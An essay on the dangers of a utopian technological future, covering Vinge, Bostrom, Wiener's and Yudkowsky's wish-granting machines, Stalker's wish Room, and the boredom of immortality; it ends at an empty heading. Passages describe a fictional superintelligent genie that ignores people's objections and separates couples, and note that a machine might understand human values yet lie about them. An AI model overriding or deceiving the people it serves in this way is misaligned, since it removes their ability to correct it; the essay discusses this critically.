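# The dangers of a utopian technological future: what could go wrong if we get what we wish for

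## Why a very good technological future might be frightening

The dangers of a utopian technological future are the losses and hard choices that people might face if technology ended poverty and disease, took over all the work and let people live as long as they liked. Philosophers and writers on the long-term future have usually worried more about failure, especially existential catastrophe, an event such as extinction or a permanent tyranny that destroys nearly all of humanity's long-term potential. A smaller group of writers supposes that humanity avoids catastrophe and gets the powers it hoped for, and considers how people would live with them.

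The mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) gave this worry its modern form in *Technological Singularity*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) devoted a book to it, *Deep Utopia*. It has also reached the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Stephen Cave (2026) argues that averting apocalypse is not enough. If AI as general as the human mind is going to transform society, he writes, people must decide which transformations they want.

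### Vinge's claim, from 1993 to 2014

Vinge's essay is about the technological singularity, his term for the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and older models of the future stop working. He thought this could happen through intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the brain. He argued by analogy that it would be a break with the past. Animals solve new problems at roughly the pace of natural selection, while humans can run through possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that did the same at much higher speed would be as far beyond us as we are beyond animals, and they could go on to build even better minds.

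He began his account of how this might end badly with extinction, but he did not think that was the scariest possibility. He imagined a world where minds of roughly human ability serve as components inside larger machines. Some would only process signals, while others would be quite humanlike but so single-mindedly dedicated that they would be put in a mental hospital today.

Vinge then supposes that we could "tailor the Singularity" and fulfill our most extravagant hopes. Humans would become their own successors, and those who preferred to stay as they were would be treated kindly. There would be a golden age in which progress continued, and people could live for as long as the universe lasted. Oddly, the best future he could think of might include a comforting illusion, in which the unaltered humans appeared to be masters of godlike slaves.

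In this "brightest and kindest world", he found the philosophical problems intimidating. An immortal mind must either start repeating itself or grow into something with little fellow-feeling for the person it began as. Minds that can copy and merge pieces of themselves, and expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit the task, no longer have the boundaries on which our idea of a person rests. From one angle, he thought, the best case looked a lot like the worst. But he thought it too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil, which assumes separate, unchanging minds with narrow channels between them, and he did not conclude that it would be bad. He also expected that knowledge, memory and thought need never be lost.

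Vinge can claim both that nobody can predict life after the singularity and that the good version would be troubling, because the second claim doesn't rest on prediction. He starts from what we wish for, and asks what it would take for a person to live a billion years. We can partly answer that by thinking about persons, whatever the machines turn out to be like. Vinge also became less sure about unpredictability later. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organised an exchange in which a dozen or so writers commented on the singularity, and several of them, including Hanson and Bostrom, doubted that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Vinge replied that his intuition still favoured the strong claim, but that he had come to find a more level-headed view increasingly plausible.

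Vinge stated the worry most sharply in the same exchange. The Australian writer Damien Broderick had been amazed that so many people denounce the prospect of an indefinitely long life. Vinge agreed with Broderick, but added that radical optimism "has apocalyptic endpoints" even without hidden "monkey's paw" tricks. In W. W. Jacobs's 1902 story "The Monkey's Paw", a couple use a magic paw to wish for money and receive it as compensation for the death of their son. Vinge could imagine living a thousand years, or ten thousand, but to live a million or a billion he would have to become something much greater than he was. He did not object to this, but said it meant the goal was no longer quite what it had seemed.

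In a reply to the physicist Michael Nielsen, Vinge recalled his earlier idea that after the singularity, humans could perhaps attain any goal that they could state and whose success they could objectively measure. He then asked, "So, what do you do after that, Human?" He granted that Nielsen had found clear goals that would stay out of reach. The two conditions also exclude many other goals. Curing a disease meets both, but living well meets neither, at least until people agree on what would count as success. The power Vinge describes would therefore be of little help with hard questions such as how to live.

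In *A Chat with Vernor Vinge*, John Ottinger (2011) asked Vinge whether the singularity was more likely to be good or bad for humans. Vinge replied that the consequences were essentially unknowable. They could be positive, he said, but so extremely positive that they would raise basic questions about the meaning of things people had always yearned for, such as immortality. In *Will Computers Take Over the World?* (2014), from the radio programme Studio 360, he told host Kurt Andersen that he found the situation scary because it was "sort of the radical end point of optimism". He said that anyone who thinks seriously about overcoming the barriers people have cried out against for millennia will find the prospect frightening.

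Vinge never set this out as a formal argument, but his statements over those two decades suggest one. People formed their oldest wishes, above all the wish not to die, when nobody could have more than a little of what they wished for, so nobody had to work out what having all of it would mean. Technology might one day supply all of it. Anyone who works out what that would mean finds that either the wisher has to change or the thing wished for was never quite what it seemed.

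The early steps are hard to dispute. The last one needs separate support for each wish, and Vinge gives it for endless life and, more sketchily, for the merging of minds. Even if a wish would change us, it doesn't follow that the change would be bad, and Vinge did not draw that conclusion. Fear may still be reasonable, just as people are often afraid before they emigrate, even when they are right to go.

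### Bostrom's ladder of utopias

Vinge's remarks are vague about how much success it takes before the trouble starts. Bostrom is more exact, because he sorts utopias by how many kinds of problem they have solved.

The far end of his scale is technological maturity, a condition in which a civilisation's control over nature is close to the physical maximum. It is defined by what people or their machines can do, whereas the singularity is a turning point defined by who does the thinking. In principle, either could come without the other. In Clearer Thinking's interview *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom allowed that humanity could get most of the same powers without advanced AI by writing a separate program for every task in the economy, though he thinks AI is the far more realistic route. Vinge was less hopeful, and expected progress without superhuman minds to end in a glut of technical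 riches that nobody ever properly absorbed.

Smith's review, *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, goes through the rungs in order. The lowest is a utopia of government and culture, in which people still have the old problems but handle them better. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Book Review* that there is still sickness and death, but at least everyone has free, high-quality health care.

Medieval peasants imagined plenty as the Land of Cockaigne, where the walls were made of sausages and the sky rained cheese. Cuthbertson remarks in *AI and the meaning of life* that, by their standards, people with full refrigerators and delivery apps already live there.

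On the third rung, nobody has to work for a living. Smith observes that Bill Gates is already there, since he does not need a job and would take one only for some other reason, such as status. He still has to brush his teeth, however. On the fourth rung he would not, because his teeth would be perfectly clean before he noticed that they needed brushing. Bostrom calls this a post-instrumental world, in which machines do everything better than people and no practical purpose requires human effort. In a harder case, which Cuthbertson quotes, Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent AI could be such a good substitute parent that people would slightly harm their children by looking after them themselves.

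The highest level is the plastic utopia, where people can change anything they want, including their own bodies, moods and desires. Someone who wanted to speak Portuguese could have the language edited into her brain, and removed when she lost interest.

Each rung removes something different. The lower two remove hunger, injustice and some disease, and hardly anyone would want those back. Bostrom says that getting rid of the bad things might be reason enough to want such a future. The third rung removes the need for paid work. That troubles many people, but Bostrom considers it a fairly superficial problem, according to the philosopher Matthew Hammerton's review of the book, also titled *Deep Utopia* (2024). Bostrom spends most of the book on the fourth rung, where people lose nearly every practical reason to make an effort, which he calls deep redundancy. On the last rung, the plastic utopia,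 people need not even stay the same from one week to the next. Vinge's fears are almost entirely about this rung. Arena Magazine's *a solved world* objects that Bostrom's utopia is too full of recognisable humans, because anyone who lived to see such a world would change, and would want to.

Even in a technological utopia, some wishes would go unmet. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, points to positional goods, whose value lies in having more than others or in being first. Bostrom's example is two billionaires who each want the longest yacht in the world. Either could have it, but no amount of growth will give it to both. Vinge suggests that people might attain any goal they can state and measure. The length of a yacht is easy to measure, so his idea holds at most for wishes taken one at a time.

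The ladder also raises a puzzle about how people judge such worlds. Bostrom says in the Clearer Thinking interview that removing childhood leukaemia from the present world simply makes it better, but that as more improvements of that kind are added, the picture eventually stops being attractive. He compares this to cosmetic surgery, where removing one blemish helps but removing the fortieth may not. He adds that it is hard to describe a utopia that even the person describing it would badly want to live in. Alexander had the same trouble after finishing the book, and was not sure he could write a story about people in Bostrom's utopia whose lives would strike an outsider as happy and meaningful.

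One explanation for the recoil is that the improved worlds really do get worse past some point. Bostrom's explanation is that people's goals and sense of who they are depend on where they are now, so life in a very distant world looks like somebody else's. If he is right, the recoil is better evidence that we would lose much of what we now recognise as our own lives in getting there than that life there would be bad for those who lived it. That loss is closer to what Vinge feared.

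### Three worries about getting what we wish for

People who say that utopia might go wrong can mean quite different things by it, and what would help depends on which they mean.

People who warn about getting what we wish for may mean that a wish can be granted in a way that fits its words but not its intent, as in "The Monkey's Paw." The solution is to say more exactly what we want, or to ask something that understands the request.

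Or they may mean that people get what they intended and it turns out badly. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* quotes John Maynard Keynes, who worried about this. He thought no people could look forward to the age of leisure and abundance without dread, because humans have trained too long to strive and not to enjoy. He added that the behaviour of the wealthy classes of his day made the outlook very depressing. Better knowledge of what makes a life go well would help in this case, but a more faithful servant would not, because nothing was misunderstood. Some of that knowledge is already available from people who have had money and free time for years.

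One worry remains even if a servant understands every request perfectly and people know exactly what is good for them. Suppose they ask for endless life, they get it, and it is good. A million years later, the person enjoying it may have almost nothing in common with the one who asked. Somebody will have had to decide how much of the original person to keep, which no human being has ever had to do. Vinge isolated this worry when he ruled out the monkey's paw. Hammerton puns that Bostrom's earlier book *Superintelligence* was about an existential threat and his later book is about an "existentialist" one.

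Smith raises two other serious complaints about utopia. He suspects that the rich would keep it for themselves, and he fears that believers in a coming paradise will excuse any cruelty on the way to it. Both fall outside this discussion because they involve a great many people never getting their wish.

Bostrom compares practical necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them shape. Tasks such as paying the rent and looking after their teeth give shape to people's days. Scarcity and mortality have also settled many questions before anyone could ask them, so the choices involved are easy to overlook. A woman who must earn her living doesn't decide whether her life should include work. A couple who promise to stay together until one of them dies are promising some decades, and neither has to consider ten thousand years. Parents may hope for a cheerful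 child, but they can't set the level of cheerfulness. If scarcity and death were removed and minds could be edited, each of these would become a decision, and even leaving things as they were would be an option that somebody had to choose.

It is hard to give people more options while letting those who liked the old constraints keep them. Bostrom mentions that a utopia might contain zones where its protections do not apply, so that climbing Everest there would carry a real risk of death. Alexander asks what happens when a climber falls into a crevasse and, dying, shouts that he regrets his choice and wants rescue. Should the rescuers come? Should the law allow zones where they never do? On today's Everest, bad weather and distance often make rescue impossible, but in Bostrom's world somebody would have to write the rule and take responsibility for it.

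Hammerton expects many readers to consider all this a low priority at present, and he thinks Bostrom does too little to persuade them otherwise. Bostrom's answer is that civilisation seems to be approaching a point where it will have to choose what kind of future it wants, and that it should do some thinking before then. The last century offers a small precedent. Keynes predicted that rising productivity would cut the working week to 15 hours. By Bostrom's rough estimate, people now work perhaps 25 per cent less than they did then. They used most of the productivity gain to consume more, and bought many goods to match or outdo their neighbours. Bostrom says that we chose this, though he also notes that the fancier the neighbours' clothes and cars are, the more a household has to spend just to keep up. This is a single case, and most of those people still had to earn a living. But it suggests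 that when people need to work less, rivalry can give them another reason to keep working, even if someone has raised the question of leisure well in advance, as Keynes did.

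## Wishes that go wrong in the granting

In W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*, the fatal wish is modest. Mr White, who owns the paw, says he seems to have all he wants, and asks for £200 to pay off the house only because his son Herbert suggests it. The next morning his wife wonders how two hundred pounds could possibly hurt him. That day Herbert is killed by factory machinery, and his parents receive exactly £200 for his death. After the funeral, his mother insists on wishing him alive again. Something knocks at the door, and Mr White, who could recognise the body only by its clothes, uses the third wish as she draws the bolt. Jacobs does not state the wish, but when his wife opens the door the road is empty.

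Whether better wording would have saved the Whites depends on whether the paw is meant to do harm. The soldier who brings it says a holy man enchanted it to show that people who interfere with fate suffer for it. In that case, a more careful wish would only have gone wrong in a different way. Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, read the story without assuming malice. Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He compared the story to that of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. He took both to be about magic that carries out wishes literally. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener wrote that such magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for".

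Wiener expected the same of automatic machines, particularly machines that learn. A bottle factory set to maximise output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he realised he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that had learned strategy from war games might choose a strategy that won on points but lost the country. Wiener thought machines could surprise their makers without superhuman intelligence. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, draughts programs of the time could already beat the people who wrote them.

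Wiener thought an off switch would not be enough, because somebody has to know when to use it. He compared the owner of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he can't sense where his limbs are. People mostly get what they want in stages, checking how things are going and turning back if they must. They lose that chance if a machine finishes before anyone can inspect the result. Wiener also put little faith in devices designed to fail harmlessly, since engineers can design them only for dangers they have already recognised. He advised being quite sure that the purpose we put into the machine is the one we really have.

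### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to show how much that advice demands. He imagined a mindless wish-granting device, the Outcome Pump, with a tiny time machine inside that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If the user sets it for heads and tosses a coin, the coin comes up heads, because any run that ended in tails would have started over. The pump can't break the laws of physics, and if the outcome is too improbable, the device fails before producing it.

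The user can also shift the odds by degrees. Each outcome gets its own probability of causing a reset, and its final odds are proportional to its original probability multiplied by its chance of escaping a reset. If heads causes a reset 99% of the time and tails only 1%, a fair coin will end up tails by 99 to 1. Someone with a machine that dispenses money could make a reset less likely the more money appeared, and get a large sum without knowing the maximum.

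Now a man in a wheelchair sees that his elderly mother is inside a burning building. The pump can't take instructions in English, but it has scanners, so he shows it her photograph and sets the chance of a reset to fall as she gets farther from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes, and the blast hurls her body into the air, away from the centre.

He could add a clause against scattering the building over a wide area, but then she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky parodies the next attempt as a wish that forbids explosions, crumbling walls, and waiting until the fire is out so that a rescue worker can remove the corpse. Each clause records one judgement the man would have made if he had thought of the case, and the number of possible cases is unlimited.

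Most of them never occur to him, because people don't think of plans that awful in the first place. A human rescuer wouldn't even consider blowing up the building, so the request sounds much safer than it is. Yudkowsky thinks some early biologists made a similar mistake. They considered only the solutions they would have chosen themselves, and so expected selection in favour of small populations to make animals restrain their breeding. When experimenters imposed such selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females.

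Even after ruling out disasters, the man would still have to rank the acceptable outcomes. He would presumably accept the death of the family dog if a car hit it while it was running for help. Would he accept the death of a convicted murderer who went in after her? Would it matter if she were terminally ill, with eighteen months to live? Yudkowsky grants that a finite description could cover every answer the man would give, but he expects it to be very long. He concludes that no wish smaller than "an entire human morality" is safe.

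He therefore sorts genies into three kinds. The first kind shares all the wisher's standards, and one can safely tell it to do whatever one ought to wish for. No wish is safe with the second kind, which includes the pump. The third is too weak or too stupid to do much harm. He adds that a genie of the first kind doesn't even need a wish, since it could act without being asked.

Yudkowsky probably makes his pump sound more dangerous than it has to be. Suppose an ordinary rescue is ten thousand times likelier than an explosion that throws the mother clear. The pump will then make the explosion the likelier result only if its settings favour it by more than ten thousand to one. They might here, because the man has rewarded every extra metre. If he had counted all outcomes as equally good so long as she was a hundred metres away within twenty minutes, the likeliest result might well have been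 that a firefighter carried her out. Some readers of the essay have made this objection, and it seems right about wishes that had a fair chance of coming true anyway. It is less reassuring about utopian wishes. Nobody has a fair chance of living for a billion years, so the pump would have no ordinary way to grant that wish.

### Understanding, specifying and caring

The pump can't understand English, and that may seem to be the whole problem. By 2023, some machines could. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 generally did what its users intended, even when that differed from what they literally said, and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. He took this as evidence that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had overestimated part of the problem.

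Barnett distinguished between understanding what people value, providing a usable measure of value, and acting on that measure. A machine may understand what people value but keep the knowledge to itself or lie about it. A usable measure is one that people can consult about any outcome and get a sound answer from. Barnett thought GPT-4 was well on the way to providing one, at about the level of an ordinary person's judgement. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, and a machine that provides such a measure may not act on it.

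In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to his essay, complaining that people were misrepresenting it as a prediction that superintelligent machines would struggle to understand human values. He pointed out that the pump isn't an AI. He had meant that human values are complex, so a great deal has to be built into a machine's goals, however much the machine knows.

Barnett has the stronger argument about specification when requests are familiar. A language model can now infer that a son wants his mother out alive without anyone writing clauses about gas mains and windows. But Barnett's standard is the judgement of ordinary people, and they have no settled judgement about much of what a utopia would offer. Vinge, for example, wondered what would be left of a man after a million years. A model trained on human writing can summarise what people have said about that, but people have not agreed on an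 answer.

Yudkowsky's short story "Failed Utopia #4-2" (2009) is about the remaining gap, between understanding people and caring what they want. Stephen Grass wakes in a stone cell. His body is younger, a fingertip he lost long ago has grown back, and his wedding ring is gone. A weeping woman, more beautiful than any he has met, is in the cell with a withered figure. The figure explains that a man who was "almost wise" found a young genie and raised it, feeding it knowledge, until one day it grew up in about three hours. The woman tells Stephen that the genie is a self-improving artificial intelligence.

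The genie's maker wished for people to be happy, since he thought this wish contained all the others. He also gave the genie 107 precautions, including that it must never want to lie, to arrange people's lives from outside or, above all, to tamper with their minds. The genie has kept to the list. It has ended ageing, made lethal violence impossible and provided a mild climate with plenty of food. It has also concluded that men and women can't make each other as happy as partners designed for the purpose could. It could close the gap by changing people's minds, but the list forbids that. So it has moved all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away, and created new companions for both. The woman in the cell is one of these companions, created five minutes ago.

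The precaution that sounds most humane therefore leads the genie to break up Stephen's marriage. Each clause rules out some ways of reaching the goal, and a powerful enough optimiser takes the best way left, which whoever wrote the clauses may hate more than the ones they ruled out.

When Stephen protests, the genie understands him and can predict every argument he will make. It even knows what different design people would have wanted its maker to choose if they had foreseen the result. None of this changes what it does, because nobody programmed it to care. Its maker deliberately left people's objections off the list, reasoning that people can be mistaken about what will make them happy. That is true, as Keynes's fears about leisure suggest, but it is dangerous to disregard their objections when building something that can overrule everybody.

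One precaution does respond to what people say. The genie will cease to exist once 90% of humanity has asked for its death. The total is about 89.8% when Stephen makes the request, and moments later the genie vanishes, but everything it has done remains. Stephen's wife is alive on another world, which would take decades of engineering to reach, and the genie has told him that she will not stay faithful for that long. The shutdown clause works as designed but too late to help, which is the kind of feedback Wiener warned about.

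Many early readers of the story said they would take that world over this one. Its people have their youth back and can't murder each other, and single readers had an extra reason to like it. Yudkowsky was somewhat shocked, though he admitted that he would probably make the swap himself, because people are dying now and the survivors would have longer to build something better. The readers' preference is a useful corrective to the story's horror, because a botched wish can still leave most people better off. It is also hard to say what went wrong, since Stephen may well be content within weeks, as the genie expects, and may no longer want what he is now weeping for.

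### A wish that nobody would regret

Letting the wisher judge the outcome afterward is an obvious fix, but it fails if the outcome prevents them from judging. Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump includes a crude version of this fix, an Emergency Regret Button. The pump avoids, at almost any cost, futures in which the user presses the button. When the man in the wheelchair reaches for it, a burning beam crushes him before he can press it, so the pump doesn't treat this future as one to avoid.

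A reader of "Failed Utopia #4-2" proposed a more general wish, for a future in which he would not regret having made the wish. Another replied that the genie would grant it by removing his capacity for regret. The genie could also kill him, or make him forget that he had ever met a genie and change nothing else. Regret is a state of mind, so anything that can alter minds can remove regret more easily than it can create a good future. Where people can edit desires at will, a lack of regret is weak evidence that anything has gone well.

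The reader had anticipated part of this problem. He had specified that the regret that counts is that of the wisher as he is when he makes the wish, but informed about the future on offer. This is much better, because hardly anyone who learned beforehand that the genie meant to remove his capacity for regret would approve. That future therefore fails the test, as does the one with the falling beam.

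But it is hard to inform a person about a million years. If the genie summarises, it has to choose what to include and in what order, and a clever enough summary could win approval for nearly anything. If it enlarges the wisher's mind until the whole story fits, the wisher may no longer be the person whose verdict was supposed to count. Every future might also fail the test, since a fully informed person might find something to regret in each. And a single wisher's approval protects only the wisher, since a tyrant might regret nothing about a future in which other people suffer.

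The test also requires a choice between the judgment of the earlier person and that of the later one. Stephen in the cell would veto Mars, but ten years later, settled and happy, he might be glad that nobody had asked him. Even without a genie, a man of fifty may love a life that he would have refused at twenty. Giving the younger self a veto would prevent some good changes, but if the older self decides, a genie can get approval by turning the person into someone who approves. Yudkowsky's own proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition", relies on what people would want if they knew more and had thought further, so it must also specify which changes to a person count as thinking further.

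### The Room in Stalker

In Andrei Tarkovsky's film *Stalker* (1979), a guide known as the Stalker leads two men, the Writer and the Professor, through a forbidden area called the Zone. They are heading for a Room that is said to grant a visitor's innermost wish, whatever he asks for aloud. The brother of the Stalker's teacher, Porcupine, died in the Zone. Porcupine came home from the Room, soon became very rich, and hanged himself a week later.

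At the threshold the Writer works out why Porcupine killed himself. Porcupine had gone to ask for his brother's life, but the Room gave him money because that was what he wanted most, and he could not live with knowing this. The Writer then decides not to go in, because he doesn't trust what he would find in himself. The Professor has brought a bomb to keep the Room from future tyrants, but he takes it apart, and nobody enters.

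Mr White and Porcupine both end up with money and a dead relative, but for opposite reasons. The paw responds only to Mr White's words, whereas the Room disregards Porcupine's words and responds to the man himself. Porcupine would therefore have gained nothing by wording his request more carefully. If the Writer is right, the Room knows Porcupine better than he knew himself and gives him what he wants, without tricks or side effects.

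The Writer is guessing, however, and no one on screen ever sees the Room grant a wish. Even within the story, the Room's answer isn't obviously the right one. Porcupine wanted money, and he also wanted to be a man who would choose his brother. The Room counts the stronger craving as the real wish, but the real wish could just as well be the one he would have stood by. When a smoker is trying to quit, we take his side against his craving. Asking a machine to do "what I really want" doesn't specify whether it should grant what the person does wish for, as the Room does, or what he should wish for, as Yudkowsky's safe genie does. Better mind-reading can't settle this, because the person really has both wants.

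Better wording would have helped the Whites if the paw was only literal-minded. In general, it helps when people know what they want and can foresee which ways of getting it they would hate. A machine that understood the point of a request would help more, because it could fill in what the request left out. It would save the mother in the burning building if it also cared about doing so. Stephen's genie shows that a machine can understand without caring, and making it care is the harder task for its builders. But even a machine that did both would not solve Porcupine's problem, because he disagreed with himself about what he wanted.

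A wish can also go wrong when the people making it have worded it well and know what they are hoping for. Wiener once had dinner with some doctors, one of them a Nobel laureate, who discussed a radical attack on old age, after which people might die only by accident. He found the idea consoling at first and then "very terrifying", above all for the doctors. He thought humanity could not survive if every life went on indefinitely, so someone would have to decide when to stop prolonging each one, and patients would come to see their doctor as a possible executioner. The fear of overcrowding was typical of the 1960s, and a civilisation with far greater powers might find room for everyone. Even so, once medicine could always offer more years, people would die of old age only when somebody chose to let it happen.

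## Living forever and staying the same person

Suppose medicine can always offer another year, and nobody ever chooses to stop. Vinge thought the trouble would then come from inside the mind. His argument takes up only a few sentences of the 1993 essay, and in outline it runs:

1. A mind that stays at the same capacity and lives long enough will look more like "a repeating tape loop" than a person.
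2. To go on living as a person, it therefore has to grow.
3. Once it has grown enough, it will have little fellow-feeling for the mind that wanted to live.
4. So a wish for endless life turns into a wish to be succeeded by somebody else.

Vinge doesn't draw the argument's final conclusion. He writes that the later being would be everything the original was, "but vastly more", and compares it to new life growing gradually out of old. He expected a mind that doesn't grow to become a tape loop after a few thousand years. In 1998 he could imagine living ten thousand, so he probably didn't hold that figure firmly. The figure is still worth checking, because the rest of the argument depends on what happens to such a mind.

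### When a memory fills up

The calculation depends on how fast people store information and how much a brain can hold. In *How Much Do People Remember?*, Landauer (1986) used measured rates of learning and forgetting to estimate how much an adult remembers, a method Merkle (1988) explains in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*. In the experiments Landauer analysed, people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music. Minutes or days later they took tests, often true-or-false or multiple-choice, so that even a vague memory would count. Landauer compared their scores with those of people who had never seen the material, and divided the difference by the time spent memorising. The rate was about two bits per second for every kind of material, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Over a lifetime, this adds up to a little over a billion bits, or a few hundred megabytes.

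In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that people take in information and act on it at about ten bits per second. An expert typist, for example, types ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. At that rate, a person who never slept would take in about 30 billion bits in a century.

For capacity, Zheng and Meister multiply the brain's 100 trillion or so synapses, the connections between neurons, by five bits each. They get 500 trillion bits, which they consider a vast overestimate because it assumes that every combination of connections would make a working brain. *Artificial Stupidity* cites much looser bounds from the computing pioneer Alan Turing, between 10 billion and 1,000 trillion bits. Dividing capacity by rate gives the age at which a mind that forgot nothing would run out of room:

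| Capacity | Full at 2 bits per second | Full at 10 bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion bits (Turing's lower bound) | 160 years | 32 years |
| 500 trillion bits (Zheng and Meister) | 8 million years | 1.6 million years |
| 1,000 trillion bits (Turing's upper bound) | 16 million years | 3.2 million years |

A memory that filled up after 3,000 years would hold about 190 billion to 950 billion bits, which is well within Turing's bounds. Those bounds are therefore consistent with Vinge's figure of a few thousand years, but also with a few million years.

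The rates are uncertain too. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's objection that the limit of ten bits per second applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. If the brain also stores much of what it handles unconsciously, it will fill up sooner. Zheng and Meister doubt that it stores much, and give the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens' visual cortex partly rewired itself to match the stripes, which Zheng and Meister calculate amounted to learning about two bits.

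It also isn't clear how much of the raw capacity a person could use. Landauer speculated that people retrieve facts so flexibly because the brain has far more hardware than it needs for what it stores. On these figures, the surplus is about 500,000 to one. If people need all of that surplus, their memories are already close to full at the end of an ordinary life.

When a memory is full, storing something new means losing something old, as already happens to people who can't name the children they sat next to at school. This doesn't put the mind in a loop. For a strict loop, the brain would have to return to exactly the same state and then have exactly the same experiences. A memory of 500 trillion bits has so many possible states that writing down their number would take about 150 trillion digits. Even Turing's lower bound gives a number with three billion digits. A mind that entered a new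 state a thousand times a second would go through about 95 trillion states in 3,000 years, and a memory of just 47 bits has more possible states than that. The number of possible states only limits how long a mind could go without repeating itself. A very simple mind might start repeating much sooner, as a clock does every twelve hours, for reasons other than a lack of memory.

Exact repetition might matter to someone who lived literally forever. The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argue in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that living forever is impossible, because a civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy and information, and so could have only a finite, though huge, stream of consciousness. Vinge's fallback was to live as long as the universe lasts, and nobody would run out of states in that time and be forced into an exact repeat.

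So the tape loop has to mean something looser. It could mean that the themes of a life repeat. A woman whose tastes and talents never changed might spend every century falling for the same sort of man, quarrelling with him about money and taking up the cello again. No two centuries would match in detail, but anyone who had watched several could guess how the next would go. Or it could mean that she forgets her past. If she can remember only the last thousand years, at five thousand she has forgotten the first four thousand, probably including her parents' faces and the language she spoke as a child. This life isn't much like a loop, since it may never return to where it started.

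It also avoids Vinge's choice between repeating and growing. Her mind has stayed the same size, but its contents have been replaced, so she may have as little in common with the young woman who wanted to live as any superhuman would.

She could keep records. Ten bits per second for a billion years comes to about 40 petabytes, which would fit into a large data centre today. But reading them at the same rate would take her another billion years. She could look up parts of her past, as a historian does in an archive, but to have all of it in mind she would need to think far faster or follow many thoughts at once. Vinge would then be right that she had to grow.

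### The Makropulos case

The philosopher Bernard Williams reached a similar choice in 1973 by thinking about desires instead of memory. He took his example from Karel Čapek's play about Elina Makropulos, who drinks an elixir that keeps her at the same biological age for 300 years. By then she finds life so dull that she refuses to take more of the elixir and dies.

Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, reconstruct how Williams interpreted this. He distinguished between conditional desires, which people have only because they are alive, and categorical desires, which give them a reason to be alive. The desire for water is usually conditional, while the desire to see one's children grow up or to finish a novel is categorical. Williams thought that every categorical desire eventually runs out, because people either satisfy it or lose interest. Someone who lives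 long enough with the same character will therefore have nothing left that she wants to live for, and will become intolerably bored. If she instead develops completely new desires, she escapes boredom, but her future self will be too unlike her for her to hope for that future now. Williams concluded that we are lucky to have the chance to die.

Williams was writing about eternal life, but Elina is only 342 when she gives up. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler points out that the argument applies just as much to very long lives, as John Danaher reports in a post for IEET, a technology-ethics institute. The argument is therefore relevant to the longer lives that medicine might make possible, even if nobody can live forever.

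The philosopher John Martin Fischer denies that an endless life must become boring. Some pleasures are self-exhausting, as reaching the top of Everest may be for someone who wanted to do it once, but others are repeatable. Anyone will get sick of a favourite song played all day, but not necessarily of one played every few months. Fischer and Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin add that some projects have no end. Someone who sets out to read every novel, for example, will never finish, because people keep writing new ones. Shelly Kagan doubts that this is enough to prevent boredom. He imagines someone who has visited all the great museums in the galaxy and seen billions of wonderful works of art. There are always more that she hasn't seen, but they are no longer new in a way that can interest her.

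According to Alexander's *Book Review*, Bostrom isn't sure whether someone who lived for a billion years would exhaust all possible art. He suggests that people could slightly adjust their idea of what is interesting each time they ran out, and so notice finer and finer differences. This would keep them interested, but each adjustment would change them a little, and over a billion years the changes might add up to the new character that Williams described.

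Bostrom also replies that a long life could stay enjoyable without novelty. A person may get all she can out of Shakespeare in a few decades, but her 162,330th cup of tea, on her 200th birthday, may be just as good as one she drank a century before. He imagines that even a life with no further growth could be like a kaleidoscope, in which the patterns keep changing although the rules do not. If Vinge's tape loop means only that the themes repeat, he may be describing the same life less favorably.

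Williams seems to have drawn too sharp a line between pleasures and reasons for living. A defender could say that people enjoy tea because they happen to be alive but don't stay alive for it, so it can't replace the desires that Elina lost. That is partly right, but plenty of old people who have finished their life's work still want to live, to see what comes up in the garden or to spend time with Thursday's visitor. If such pleasures are enough to keep someone going at ninety, it isn't obvious why they should stop being enough at nine hundred.

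Forgetting also reduces boredom. Christopher Belshaw points out that being bored by *Hamlet* on the twentieth visit depends on remembering the first nineteen. If a mind is too small to hold its whole past, as Vinge worries, it can't be bored by all of it, which partly answers Williams's worry. The woman who takes up the cello every century may be delighted each time.

Roy Perrett finds the prospect of such a life "nauseating", because she repeatedly makes the same progress and loses it. It is hard to know in advance whether she would mind. A. G. Gorman argues that people can't tell whether they would find it futile to restart a project they had forgotten, unless they have already lived much longer than anyone has. Gorman and David Beglin think this kind of ignorance is a strong reason to stay mortal. Pereira and Timmerman answer that refusing immortality is just as risky, since it could mean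 missing an infinite amount of good.

The gamble is much smaller if people can change their minds. Cave distinguishes medical immortality, in which nobody dies of age or illness but people can still die in other ways, from true immortality, which nothing can end. Technology could at most provide the medical kind. Elina had it, in effect, and when she was tired of living she stopped taking the elixir. Someone in her position can try another decade and then decide whether to continue, so she doesn't have to know at forty whether she will enjoy the year 900,000. Deciding to stop still wouldn't be easy, but the danger of everlasting boredom, as opposed to a boring century or two, is not a good reason to refuse medical immortality.

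### How much of a person has to last

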